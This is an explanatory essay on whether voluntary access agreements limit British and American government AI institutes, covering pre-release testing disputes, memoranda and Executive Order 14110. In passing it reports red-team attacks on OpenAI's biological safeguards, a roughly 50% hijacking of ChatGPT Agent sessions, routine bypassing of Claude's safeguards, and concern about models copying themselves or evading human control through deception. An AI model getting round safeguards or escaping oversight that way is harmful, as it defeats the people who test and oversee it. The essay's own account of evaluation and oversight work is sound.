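# Voluntary developer access agreements as a limit on government AI institutes' authority

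## What access agreements are and how they might limit an institute

A government AI institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and publishes methods or guidance, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain founded the first, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. According to *Our First Year*, a review of the British institute by Ilott and Leung, its director and chief technology officer, ten such institutes belonged to an international network by late 2024.

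The institutes work mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind let the institutes test these models under access agreements. These are memoranda or similar documents in which a developer agrees to open its models to an institute and faces no legal penalty if it stops. Some critics hold that an institute that relies on such agreements cannot set rules that the same developers must follow. Others reply that the institutes were never asked to set such rules.

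### Why the tester needs the developer

Before release, a model runs only on machines its developer controls, so outsiders can query it only if the developer gives them access. After release, anyone can use it, but the public product has safeguards and limits on how many questions a user may send. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that the safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and that the limits can leave testers with too few answers for reliable statistics. For example, a model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but be trained to refuse. Anyone estimating the danger needs to know which, because users sometimes find ways around refusals.

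The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the British institute tests models. Software sends the model sets of questions and grades the answers against expert-written rubrics. Other tests give the model tools and a task, such as finding a string of text in a target computer system. Specialists also probe the model by hand, and researchers run trials that compare people using the model with people who have only, for example, internet search. A quick automated round takes one to two weeks, including checking and reporting; the deepest kind takes several weeks. For thorough testing, the institute wants several things that only the developer can supply before release: a version of the model without refusal training, a way to switch safeguards on and off, the ability to train the model further, talks with the developer's own testers, access to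 their results, and enough time to test.

### What each form of access reveals

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines black-box access as letting testers only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access also lets them see some internal components, and white-box access lets them see everything, including the weights (the numbers a model acquires in training).

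Ordinary use through an interface is the shallowest form of access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, defends it as the least that an informative audit needs, because the evidence concerns the actual system, the method works whatever the model's design, and the developer gives away little. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, accept that querying is useful but argue that it leaves auditors badly limited. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which prompts they thought of. A dangerous answer proves that the model can give one, but a run of harmless answers is much weaker evidence that it can't.

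Access to models with reduced safeguards narrows that gap. A "helpful-only" model follows instructions without having been trained to refuse harmful ones, so a tester can look for the limits of its abilities. Switching off classifiers, the separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, lets the tester learn which layer of defence is stopping an attack. In May 2025 the UK institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse with this kind of access. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company supplied helpful-only variants and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, disabled some defences so that testers could reach others, and kept its account-banning system from interfering. The institute filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI believes an attacker without this help would have found some of the same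 failures much harder to reach.

Internal documents help a tester decide where to look and how far to trust the developer's claims. Charnock and colleagues divide them into material on training data, deployment plans, internal test results and safety measures. A company may offer only a yes-or-no assurance, as OpenAI did when it told METR, an independent testing organisation, that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. Or it may hand over full reports and transcripts, which let the tester check whether a reassuring score came from a safe model or from a weak test. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave both governments information including the design of its safeguards, known vulnerabilities and detailed content policies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, complained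 in its post *Safety first?* (2024) that testers usually had no way to examine training data, which makes it hard to judge what a model might have learned.

The deepest form is access to the model itself. With grey-box access, a tester can read the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, and so estimate how likely a rare answer is without drawing thousands of samples. The tester may also fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen data) to see whether a dangerous ability returns. Full white-box access adds the model's internal states. Casper and colleagues argue that this lets evaluators mount stronger attacks, study the mechanisms behind bad behaviour and bring out dormant capabilities. According to Hurel and colleagues, developers hesitate chiefly because they fear theft of the weights and leaks of trade secrets. Google supported that project, which covers only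 non-government testers. Testers can avoid some of the risk by working on the developer's premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

Time also limits what an institute can test. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for developers treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With a longer window, however, the model may change before release, so the results would apply to a version the public never uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute raised the same concern, calling it a "bait-and-switch" dynamic.

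### Memorandum, contract and statutory power

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) is a good example of an access agreement. It runs for 36 months and promises the UK institute "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. Its general terms describe it as "voluntary, not legally binding", and it contains no penalty for stopping. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* and *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* contain the same wording. The US institute's August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, are also memoranda.

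Only one sentence of the Google DeepMind document is about testing. Most of the rest covers things the government would like from the company, such as AI for public services, a version of Google's Gemini model built around England's national curriculum, and early access to research tools for British scientists. A minister in a dispute with Google over testing might also have to consider the risk to these projects. Under the general terms, taking part will neither help nor harm the company in competitions for public contracts, so on paper the government cannot use its purchasing to reward cooperation or punish withdrawal.

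If an access agreement were an enforceable contract and the developer broke it, the institute could sue for damages or, less often, for an order to perform. The developer could still refuse to sign, negotiate what the tester sees, or decline to renew. A compulsory access power does not require the developer's consent. Legislation entitles a public body to demand a model or information about it and sets a penalty for refusal; the EU has given its AI Office such a power. A legislature can grant a right to inspect without a right to give orders, or the reverse.

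An institute's publications also vary in force. Guidance is advice that a developer may ignore. The British *Early lessons* document is weaker still, since the institute offered it to start a conversation and said it was not making robust recommendations. A voluntary standard is a specification agreed through a recognised process, exact enough for a company to claim compliance and for someone else to check the claim. NIST (2025) describes the US and British bodies as working towards best practices in measurement and standards development for AI models. A binding rule is a requirement backed by a legal penalty.

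Texts can move from one of these categories to another. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early set of proposals, suggested that experts draft safety standards that could over time become enforceable legal requirements, arguing that voluntary certification would probably not be enough by itself. If a statute requires companies to follow a standard, whoever wrote the standard has shaped a binding rule, even without the power to issue one.

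### The argument and the claims inside it

The case against relying on access agreements runs as follows.

1. An institute with no legal right of access sees only the models, versions and documents that developers choose to grant.
2. A developer can stop granting them at little cost to itself.
3. An institute that fears losing access avoids demands and findings that developers dislike.
4. So the institute cannot set rules that developers must follow.

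In *Safety first?*, under the heading "Testing without teeth", the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that evaluations mean little without a legal power to block a release. It pointed to medicines, where companies help to design trials but the regulator decides whether a drug goes on sale. The fear of losing access comes from another strand of criticism. Institutes need to be close to industry to see frontier models, and *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, repeats the worry that this closeness brings a risk of capture and weakens the appetite for tougher enforcement.

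The conclusion does not follow as the argument stands, because the first three steps are about what an institute knows and dares to ask, while the last is about its legal authority. An institute's knowledge and boldness do not determine whether it has the power to make rules. It is better to treat the argument as three claims and test each separately.

The legal-power claim is that an institute relying on access agreements cannot make binding rules. Statutes and founding documents show whether this is true of a given institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation", and it gives the institute no responsibility for release decisions. But this does not show that access agreements are the reason the institute lacks rule-making power. Parliament could give that power to a body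 that still needed developers' permission to test their models, and one such body in any country would disprove the general claim. The agreements might still help keep the institute from gaining the power if ministers cited smooth cooperation as a reason not to change the law.

The self-restraint claim is that an institute softens its demands or findings for fear of losing access. Direct evidence would be a report toned down after a developer objected, a request quietly dropped, or testimony from the institute's staff. The claim would be weaker if an institute published something damaging, or pressed for a delay, and its access did not change. An institute's silence is weak evidence either way. Ilott and Leung write that their institute cannot publish all its results because many contain sensitive material, so an outsider cannot tell whether a result was withheld for security or as a favour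 to a company.

Institutes do find faults in developers' models. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the policy think tank CEPA, credits the UK institute with finding major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. This is only weak evidence against the crudest version of the self-restraint claim, because developers were glad to hear about these flaws and could fix them. Advising against a model's release would be a harder test of an institute's willingness to oppose a developer.

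The same record suggests that developers would lose something by ending their agreements. In July 2025 CAISI found a way to take over computer sessions run by OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, with a success rate of about 50%, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A company that ended its agreement would give up expert testing of this kind, and it might provoke the legislation it hoped to avoid. The best evidence of how much developers care about either consequence is what has happened when one of them held a model back.

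The information claim is that an institute learns only what developers choose to show, so rules based on its work are poorly informed. For unreleased models, the first part is true almost by definition. The second part needs evidence that developers' choices mislead the institute, such as a danger that a tester missed with the access it had and that deeper access or later events revealed. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) gives some reason for suspicion. It found that developers' control over access programmes lets them favour research that is less commercially threatening. However, it studied outside researchers, and governments may get better terms. The accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic describe access well beyond ordinary querying, and the AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations benefited from it, but none of these accounts is independent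 because all three organisations are parties to the arrangement.

An institute might get less from a company in some respects if access were compulsory. OpenAI built special configurations for the British testers and met them roughly every week. A statute can force a company to hand over a model, but it would have trouble forcing its engineers to help in that way. Evidence that voluntary testing catches what compulsory testing of similar models catches would help refute the claim that voluntary access limits what an institute can learn.

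The usual reply to this argument is that the body that tests AI models need not also make the rules. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, take the risk of capture seriously but think institutes are better placed to work with companies because they leave regulation to other agencies. The British founding paper gives the institute much the same role, supplying evidence to a regulatory system that others run. Ilott and Leung say the tests give governments an empirical basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene".

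This reply answers the legal-power claim fairly well, provided that some other body has the power and uses the evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute disputes that this is so in Britain. Its July 2026 report, summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), praised the government institute's technical capacity but found it disconnected from regulatory action. The report asked for a dedicated regulator able to compel access and set conditions for release. The reply is weaker against the other two claims, because a regulator that wrote its rules from the government institute's reports would still depend on what developers had shown the institute and how frankly the institute had reported it.

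## Britain, 2023 to 2025: promised tests and models released without them

Britain obtained its first promise of access in May 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he persuaded all three to let a government task force test their latest models before release. The task force became the AI Safety Institute six months later.

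Sunak used looser words in public, saying in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) on 12 June that the three companies had committed to "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He did not say which models they would share, or when. A company could arguably keep that promise with a model already on sale, since priority access need not come before release. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

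TIME reports that Downing Street officials negotiated the wording of the access agreement with the companies but not the technical details. When they came to those details, they asked for the models' weights. The companies refused because handing them over to one government would make it harder to refuse others, and because they had spent millions protecting the weights from theft. Officials dropped the request when they realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and privately conceded that they should never have asked.

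They also worried that the companies would watch the tests, because a developer that knew the questions might adjust its model to pass. Under the eventual compromise, the companies kept no logs of the institute's tests and did not ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers entered no classified information. The testers asked about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, reasoning that a model able to give detailed laboratory advice about the harmless virus could do the same for the dangerous one.

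The dropped request for weights gives the self-restraint claim some support. TIME reports that officials thought it far more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them and lose access. But officials also had a technical reason to drop the request, since the tests did not need the weights. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute would ask again, "more intensely", if it came to need them.

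### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

At the close of the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to work together on testing new models before release (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. In its press release, the UK government (2023) called the testing agreement historic and said it also covered testing after release.

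The text the government published, *Safety Testing* (2023), is much weaker than the speech. It lists ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as having "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on tests. Participants acknowledged that testing should happen both before and after deployment, but no company commits to submitting a model to the British institute. The text contains no notice period, no description of the access testers would get, and no consequence for refusing. In the press release, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both welcomed the new institute, but neither promised it a model. UKTN, in *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023), could not tell whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

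The published text also gives an American company a reason to deal with the US government first. Governments accepted a role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries". Other governments keep the right to protect their citizens from models deployed on their territory, but the text does not give them the same role in testing. An American company could therefore endorse all of it and still think that Britain had no special claim to its unreleased models.

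There may have been an unpublished promise as well. TIME's account of the May 2023 Downing Street conversation includes one. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote in 2024 that Britain had secured a voluntary commitment to pre-release access from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic before the summit. The chair of the government's AI Security Institute was more cautious in its *Fourth progress report* (2024), writing that the leading companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations", though he also referred to a "testing agreement at Bletchley".

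### Politico's report and the dispute over it

The institute announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before deployment. Companies already wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, according to a Financial Times report that Gale (2024) relayed in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*. Nobody had settled the second question, which matters more because a serious fault could be a reason to delay a launch.

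In April 2024 Politico reported that the arrangement was failing. Four people close to the matter said OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and had not let the institute test them. Anthropic had released Claude 3, its strongest model, in March without a British test. Only Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, had given access before release.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and that his company was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected to "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction and said Meta's principal relationship was with the American institute. The Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, replied in its newsletter summary of the story that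 the British and American governments had already agreed to collaborate on testing. It added that people at the companies feared leaks of trade secrets and slower releases.

Some readers doubted that the companies had broken any promise. One suspected that the supposed agreement was just the vague text from the Bletchley session on testing. The newsletter conceded that nobody had published detailed terms and revised its opening paragraph to describe the evidence more carefully. It still considered a verbal agreement likely, because the companies had not denied one when Politico asked for comment. The lack of a denial is some evidence, but a company negotiating with the institute might also have preferred not to contradict the prime minister in public.

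In an online discussion, one participant disputed Politico's account of access, writing that people at the institute, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had privately called the article "very wrong". The participant said Google DeepMind was not the only developer sharing models before release, but that secrecy about unreleased models prevented anyone from saying more. The claim is second-hand and its sources are anonymous, though most of Politico's sources were also anonymous.

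Later evidence fits Politico's version better. In May 2024 the institute's progress report mentioned one frontier model that it had tested before deployment. TIME later reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch. The other early tests TIME named were of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both released after Politico's article. So Anthropic very probably released Claude 3 without a British test, as Clark's own remarks imply.

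The question about models still unreleased in April 2024 remains open. TIME's count was "at least three", and the progress report claimed "real engagement" from the leading companies on testing before release. Testers may have been examining a model that month with no public record of it. The institute could settle this by listing what it received and when, but the minister Camrose (2024) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that the institute would publish findings only after weighing proprietary, sensitive and national security concerns.

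The companies faced few consequences beyond bad publicity and then a rebuke from Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). Research Professional News reported that the committee expressed "major concern" about access. According to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, the committee asked the next government to identify any developer that had refused access in contravention of the Bletchley agreement. Being named in public would have been the heaviest penalty available, because no British body could fine the companies or hold back their models. Anthropic kept Claude 3 on sale throughout.

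### Sixteen models and no certificates

Access improved within months, without any new law. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung reported that the institute had evaluated 16 models in its first year and had worked with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024), officials said that developers came forward because the institute was "world leading". This is the institute's own explanation, but it is plausible. Anthropic released Claude 3 without the institute's tests but submitted its next major model, and the threat of legislation had not become more definite in between.

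The 16 models include some already on the market, which the institute tests regularly and can access as any customer can, so the figure does not measure how well the companies kept their promises. TIME could identify only three models that the institute had tested before launch. A useful count would also include the models the institute asked for and did not get, but the institute has not published one.

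It is also hard to tell what the tests changed. Two of TIME's sources said that the early test of Gemini Ultra found no significant new risks. Joint British and American tests of a version of Claude found that users could "routinely" get around its safeguards, and that the model was better than any other the two institutes had tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research. According to TIME, the British institute often does not disclose whether companies have acted on its findings.

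Ilott and Leung insist that the tests are not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorses a model's safety. Irving, the person in charge of the science, explained to TIME that testers can find dangers but evaluation methods are too weak to rule out all risks. He added that, with the access the institute had, some of the experiments that would give more confidence "can only be conducted at the labs." This directly supports the information claim, but it concerns how confident the institute can be, and Irving did not say that any developer had misled it.

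The Ada Lovelace Institute thought this position was inadequate. In May 2024, drawing on conversations with dozens of people in industry, civil society and academia, it criticised both the lack of power to block a release and the tests themselves. Developers can train a model on the questions that testers will use, or choose tests on which it does well. Testing a model also shows little about a product built on it, which will have its own users and setting. Many evaluators told the organisation that current tests suited companies better than the public or regulators, because companies put performance and reputational risks first.

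The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Parliament to give the government institute and sector regulators the right to demand models, training data and documentation, and to block releases that appeared too unsafe. Britain could make such access a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people. The Ada Lovelace Institute expected effective regulation to cost more than £100 million a year and suggested that industry fees might have to cover part of the cost.

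The two sides agree that a good test result does not prove a model safe, but they disagree about whether testing is worth much before anyone has the power to act on the results. The Ada Lovelace Institute called evaluation "meaningless" without enforcement powers, which goes too far, since testing can lead a developer to fix a flaw it didn't know about. If tests are as easy to game as the Ada Lovelace Institute says, a regulator that relied on them under its proposal would pass some dangerous models and perhaps block some harmless ones. The proposal to test products in their actual settings, together with sector regulators, would help, but it would require much more work than the government's institute was doing in 2024.

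The criticism is stronger on the incentives of a body that depends on goodwill. Irving, a senior member of staff, told TIME, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs", and added that this was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". His remark supports the claim that the institute had a motive for self-restraint. He did not say that the institute had softened a finding, so the remark does not prove that it did.

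### The 2025 memoranda

When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy", according to Fortune (2025). Legislation to give the institute statutory powers had been delayed, and the government began signing non-binding memoranda with individual companies, first with Anthropic that month, then with OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December.

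The memoranda were clearer than the Bletchley arrangement because each names a company and has a published text. They did not necessarily create the access, since, for example, the institute began working on OpenAI's biological safeguards two months before OpenAI signed. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the testers could also read the written reasoning of the program that monitored the model for safety, and OpenAI changed its products, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers as a result. CEPA wrote in 2026 that the institute had also reached an agreement with Microsoft.

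### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Seoul commitments

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, months before the memorandum with its London laboratory, but it had already signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, along with 15 other companies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) now lists more signatories. The Seoul commitments contain undertakings by the companies themselves, which the Bletchley text lacks.

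PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by a campaign group, relies on two of the commitments. In the first, companies promise to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and to consider external evaluations "as appropriate". In the second, they promise to explain "how, if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing those risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* explains that a separate pledge on public transparency lets companies withhold information that would increase risk or expose commercial secrets, though they should still share more detail with trusted bodies such as governments.

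Google published no safety report with the model. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow when the model was ready for production. By then Google had made the model available to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. On 9 April Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not answered questions about whether the British or American institute had tested the model.

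Google published a model card, the document that summarises its safety tests, 22 days after release, and it had only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document that mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. It did not disclose the British institute's part in the testing until August, after 60 members of both Houses of Parliament had signed an open letter organised by PauseAI's British branch.

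Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with the British institute only after 25 March. The timing is not really in dispute, since Google had the most reason to deny it. Yet in a statement that Fortune (2025) printed, the company said that its models undergo checks by the institute and others "as part of our development process", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Most readers would take this to mean testing before release. It is not public how long after release the institute received the model or what it found.

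Google did not promise in the Seoul text to let the British institute test the model before release. The words "as appropriate" and "if at all" leave a company free to involve no government, and the company can do the assessment before deployment itself. Google said it had run safety tests before release.

Google's record on the duty to explain is much worse. For five months it did not say publicly whether a government had tested the model, even when reporters asked. The words "if at all" allow a company to answer that no government took part, but they still require an answer. The exemption for commercial secrets belongs to a different pledge, and it is hard to see what secret Google would have revealed by naming a tester. PauseAI also argues that publishing so late violated the spirit of Google's promise to assess risks first. That charge is weaker, because a company can run an assessment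 before release and publish it afterwards.

The "experimental" label might have excused the delay if Google had limited the release to a small group, but the letter's signatories rejected that excuse because anyone could use the model. The voluntary commitments gave nobody but the developer the authority to decide when deployment began, so a developer could postpone every duty tied to deployment.

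The delay brought Google some unwelcome coverage and the letter to Hassabis. In July a member of Parliament had asked the government to assess whether Google had complied. The written reply, *Google* (2025), came from Feryal Clark, a minister in the technology department. She said the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the institute was in discussions with every major developer. She did not say whether Google had complied, and she welcomed a safety framework the company had recently published. Her mild reply fits the view that the institute's reliance on developers for access discourages ministers from criticising them, although the government was also courting AI companies for investment and might have been just as mild without an institute.

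By the end of the year Google DeepMind had signed its memorandum, with a promise of "priority technical access" much like the one Sunak had announced in June 2023. But signing did not guarantee a test. In September 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic, the first of the three to sign, had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute until after its release.

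## The 2024 US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

The United States signed memoranda with developers nearly six months before Britain signed its first. On 29 August 2024 NIST announced that its AI Safety Institute had concluded one with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. Under each, the institute would receive the company's "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on how to measure models' abilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

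NIST published this summary but not the memoranda. Outsiders do not know who decides whether a model counts as "major", how many days the testers get, or whether a company must supply a version without refusal training. They also do not know how long the memoranda last, whether a company can object to the publication of a finding, or how either side may leave. Britain published its later memoranda, but the public had to rely on press reports for the American ones. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the American memoranda as non-binding and pointed out that a company would face no penalty for breaking one.

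Jackson made that point as a contrast with California, where the state Senate approved SB 1047, an AI safety bill with penalties, on the day of NIST's announcement. OpenAI had opposed the bill in a letter to lawmakers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the company's memorandum by writing that it was "important that this happens at the national level", and Jackson took this as a dig at the bill. If he was right, it is a small example of a developer using a voluntary agreement to argue against a binding law. However, the bill would not have given the federal institute any new power, and one remark isn't enough to show that the memoranda kept the institute from gaining any.

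### Why NIST cannot give orders to companies

The institute could not have imposed conditions on the companies, because its parent, NIST, has no power to regulate them. A federal agency may do only what Congress has authorised, and the functions Congress gave NIST concern measurement, advice and cooperation, such as working with industry, the states and other governments on "standard practices, codes, specifications, and voluntary consensus standards", and advising government and industry on technical problems. NIST called itself "non-regulatory" on its *About Us* page, archived in 2008. According to StandardsPortal's *U.S. Standards System*, it can guide other federal agencies' work on standards but cannot control it.

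The American institute lacks legal power because it is part of NIST, not because of the access agreements. NIST dates from 1901 and was non-regulatory long before it had an AI institute. The government could have put the testers in a regulator instead, such as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports and, like NIST, belongs to the Commerce Department. NIST's lack of power may have made the agreements easier to sign, because a company risks less by showing a flawed model to an agency that cannot punish it.

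### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The memoranda soon led to published tests. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, less than eight weeks after NIST's announcement, and the American and British institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) had already tested it together. They then tested OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They said they had access to each model for a "limited period" but did not say how long. In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that more time and resources would have allowed firmer conclusions.

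Staff first ran a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in their own prompts and software that might make the model seem weaker than it was. They fixed these and then ran the full set. Many of the tasks tested the model as an agent that could act through software tools. A program sent the model a task description, ran the command the model proposed on an isolated machine, returned the output and repeated the cycle until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* also describes graded questions, probing by experts and attempts to get round the model's safeguards. All of these methods need only black-box access, so the published methods do not show that the testers had deeper access.

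The table gives some of the scores, with the best result from a comparison model in brackets. The institutes compared Sonnet with its earlier version and two OpenAI models. For o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
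| Software engineering (UK) | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The institutes warned that the smaller differences may fall within the margin of error. Most of the results were unalarming, though o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had completed. The published figures are not always consistent. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives o1 a score of 36% on one group of British hacking tasks, which would put it behind the best comparison model, but the technical report gives 46%, which would put it level. The American testers found that Sonnet, when given software tools, did better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute withheld its biology findings on both models, and the joint summaries do not explain why.

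Neither release depended on the results. In both reports the institutes wrote that nobody should take their findings as an indication of whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". They sent each company their initial findings before launch, which gave it a chance to act on them, but the company decided whether to release its model. Anthropic presumably knew from those findings that testers could routinely get round Sonnet's safeguards, and it released the model. This is less damning because, as the institutes noted, earlier research had found the same weakness in other systems, and a company may have other ways of preventing misuse.

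The public learned the results four weeks after Sonnet went on sale and 13 days after o1 did. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety document released with the model, mentioned that both institutes had tested a version of o1 but left out their findings. At launch, a customer or a member of Congress therefore had only OpenAI's account of the risks.

The o1 test also gives some support to the information claim. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that they had tested an early version without all the safeguards planned for the public product. It had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so the institutes had to write workarounds. They cautioned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher on many of the tests. The governments may therefore have underestimated the model that people went on to use, even if OpenAI did not mean to mislead anyone. A company may well have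 only an unfinished model to share before a launch.

Other limits came from the institutes' own shortage of money and staff, which a legal right of access would not have fixed. The institutes spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and they acknowledged that more attempts or better agent software might have shown the models to be more capable. TIME put the British institute's budget at around ten times that of its American partner. The American institute borrowed specialists from the National Security Agency and other federal bodies to help judge the results of the o1 tests.

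### Biden's compulsory reporting and its repeal

Besides the memoranda, the government planned to get information through mandatory reports. Executive Order 14110, the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), rested partly on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023 and gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing the most powerful models or intended to. Until the department set its own definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

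A company above the threshold had to report its training plans, how it protected training from theft or sabotage, who held the model's weights, and how it secured them. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what it had done about the problems. NIST was to write guidance on running these tests. Until then, companies had to report any results they had on certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and a model's ability to copy itself.

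This duty applied to companies that had signed no agreement, and refusing to report would have broken federal law. In other respects it was narrower than the memoranda. Companies would have to report their own test results, but officials gained no right to test the models themselves. The duty also set no minimum score, so a company could report a bad result and still launch its model. An institute with both sources could have checked the information claim by comparing its own findings with the company's.

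The order also gave NIST's advice some legal weight. Companies had to report the results of red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST", so an agency with no power to regulate would have helped to decide what a binding duty covered. Biden set a 270-day deadline for the guidance. According to NIST, the Commerce Department published the AI Safety Institute's first draft guidance for developers on managing the risks of powerful models on the 270th day. The claim about legal power is still literally true here, since the duty came from the president and the commerce secretary, but it would have mattered little to a company that the institute had written only part of it.

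President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If the Commerce Department had met its deadline, the reporting duty had lasted a little under a year. The memoranda survived, so in the United States the voluntary arrangement outlasted the compulsory one. This was due more to the use of an executive order than to compulsion in general, because a president can revoke a predecessor's order alone, but removing a reporting duty set by statute would have required a vote in Congress. The Defense Production Act was still law, but Trump stopped using it for this purpose.

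### From safety to standards and innovation

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". This was an odd description of the institute, which had no power to issue regulations and whose guidance developers were free to ignore.

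The centre was still to sign voluntary agreements with developers, test models and help industry write voluntary standards. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The new statement omitted models that evade human control through deception, which Biden's order had included. The centre was now also to assess foreign AI systems, including looking for hidden backdoors in those of adversaries, and to follow the state of international competition. It would also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

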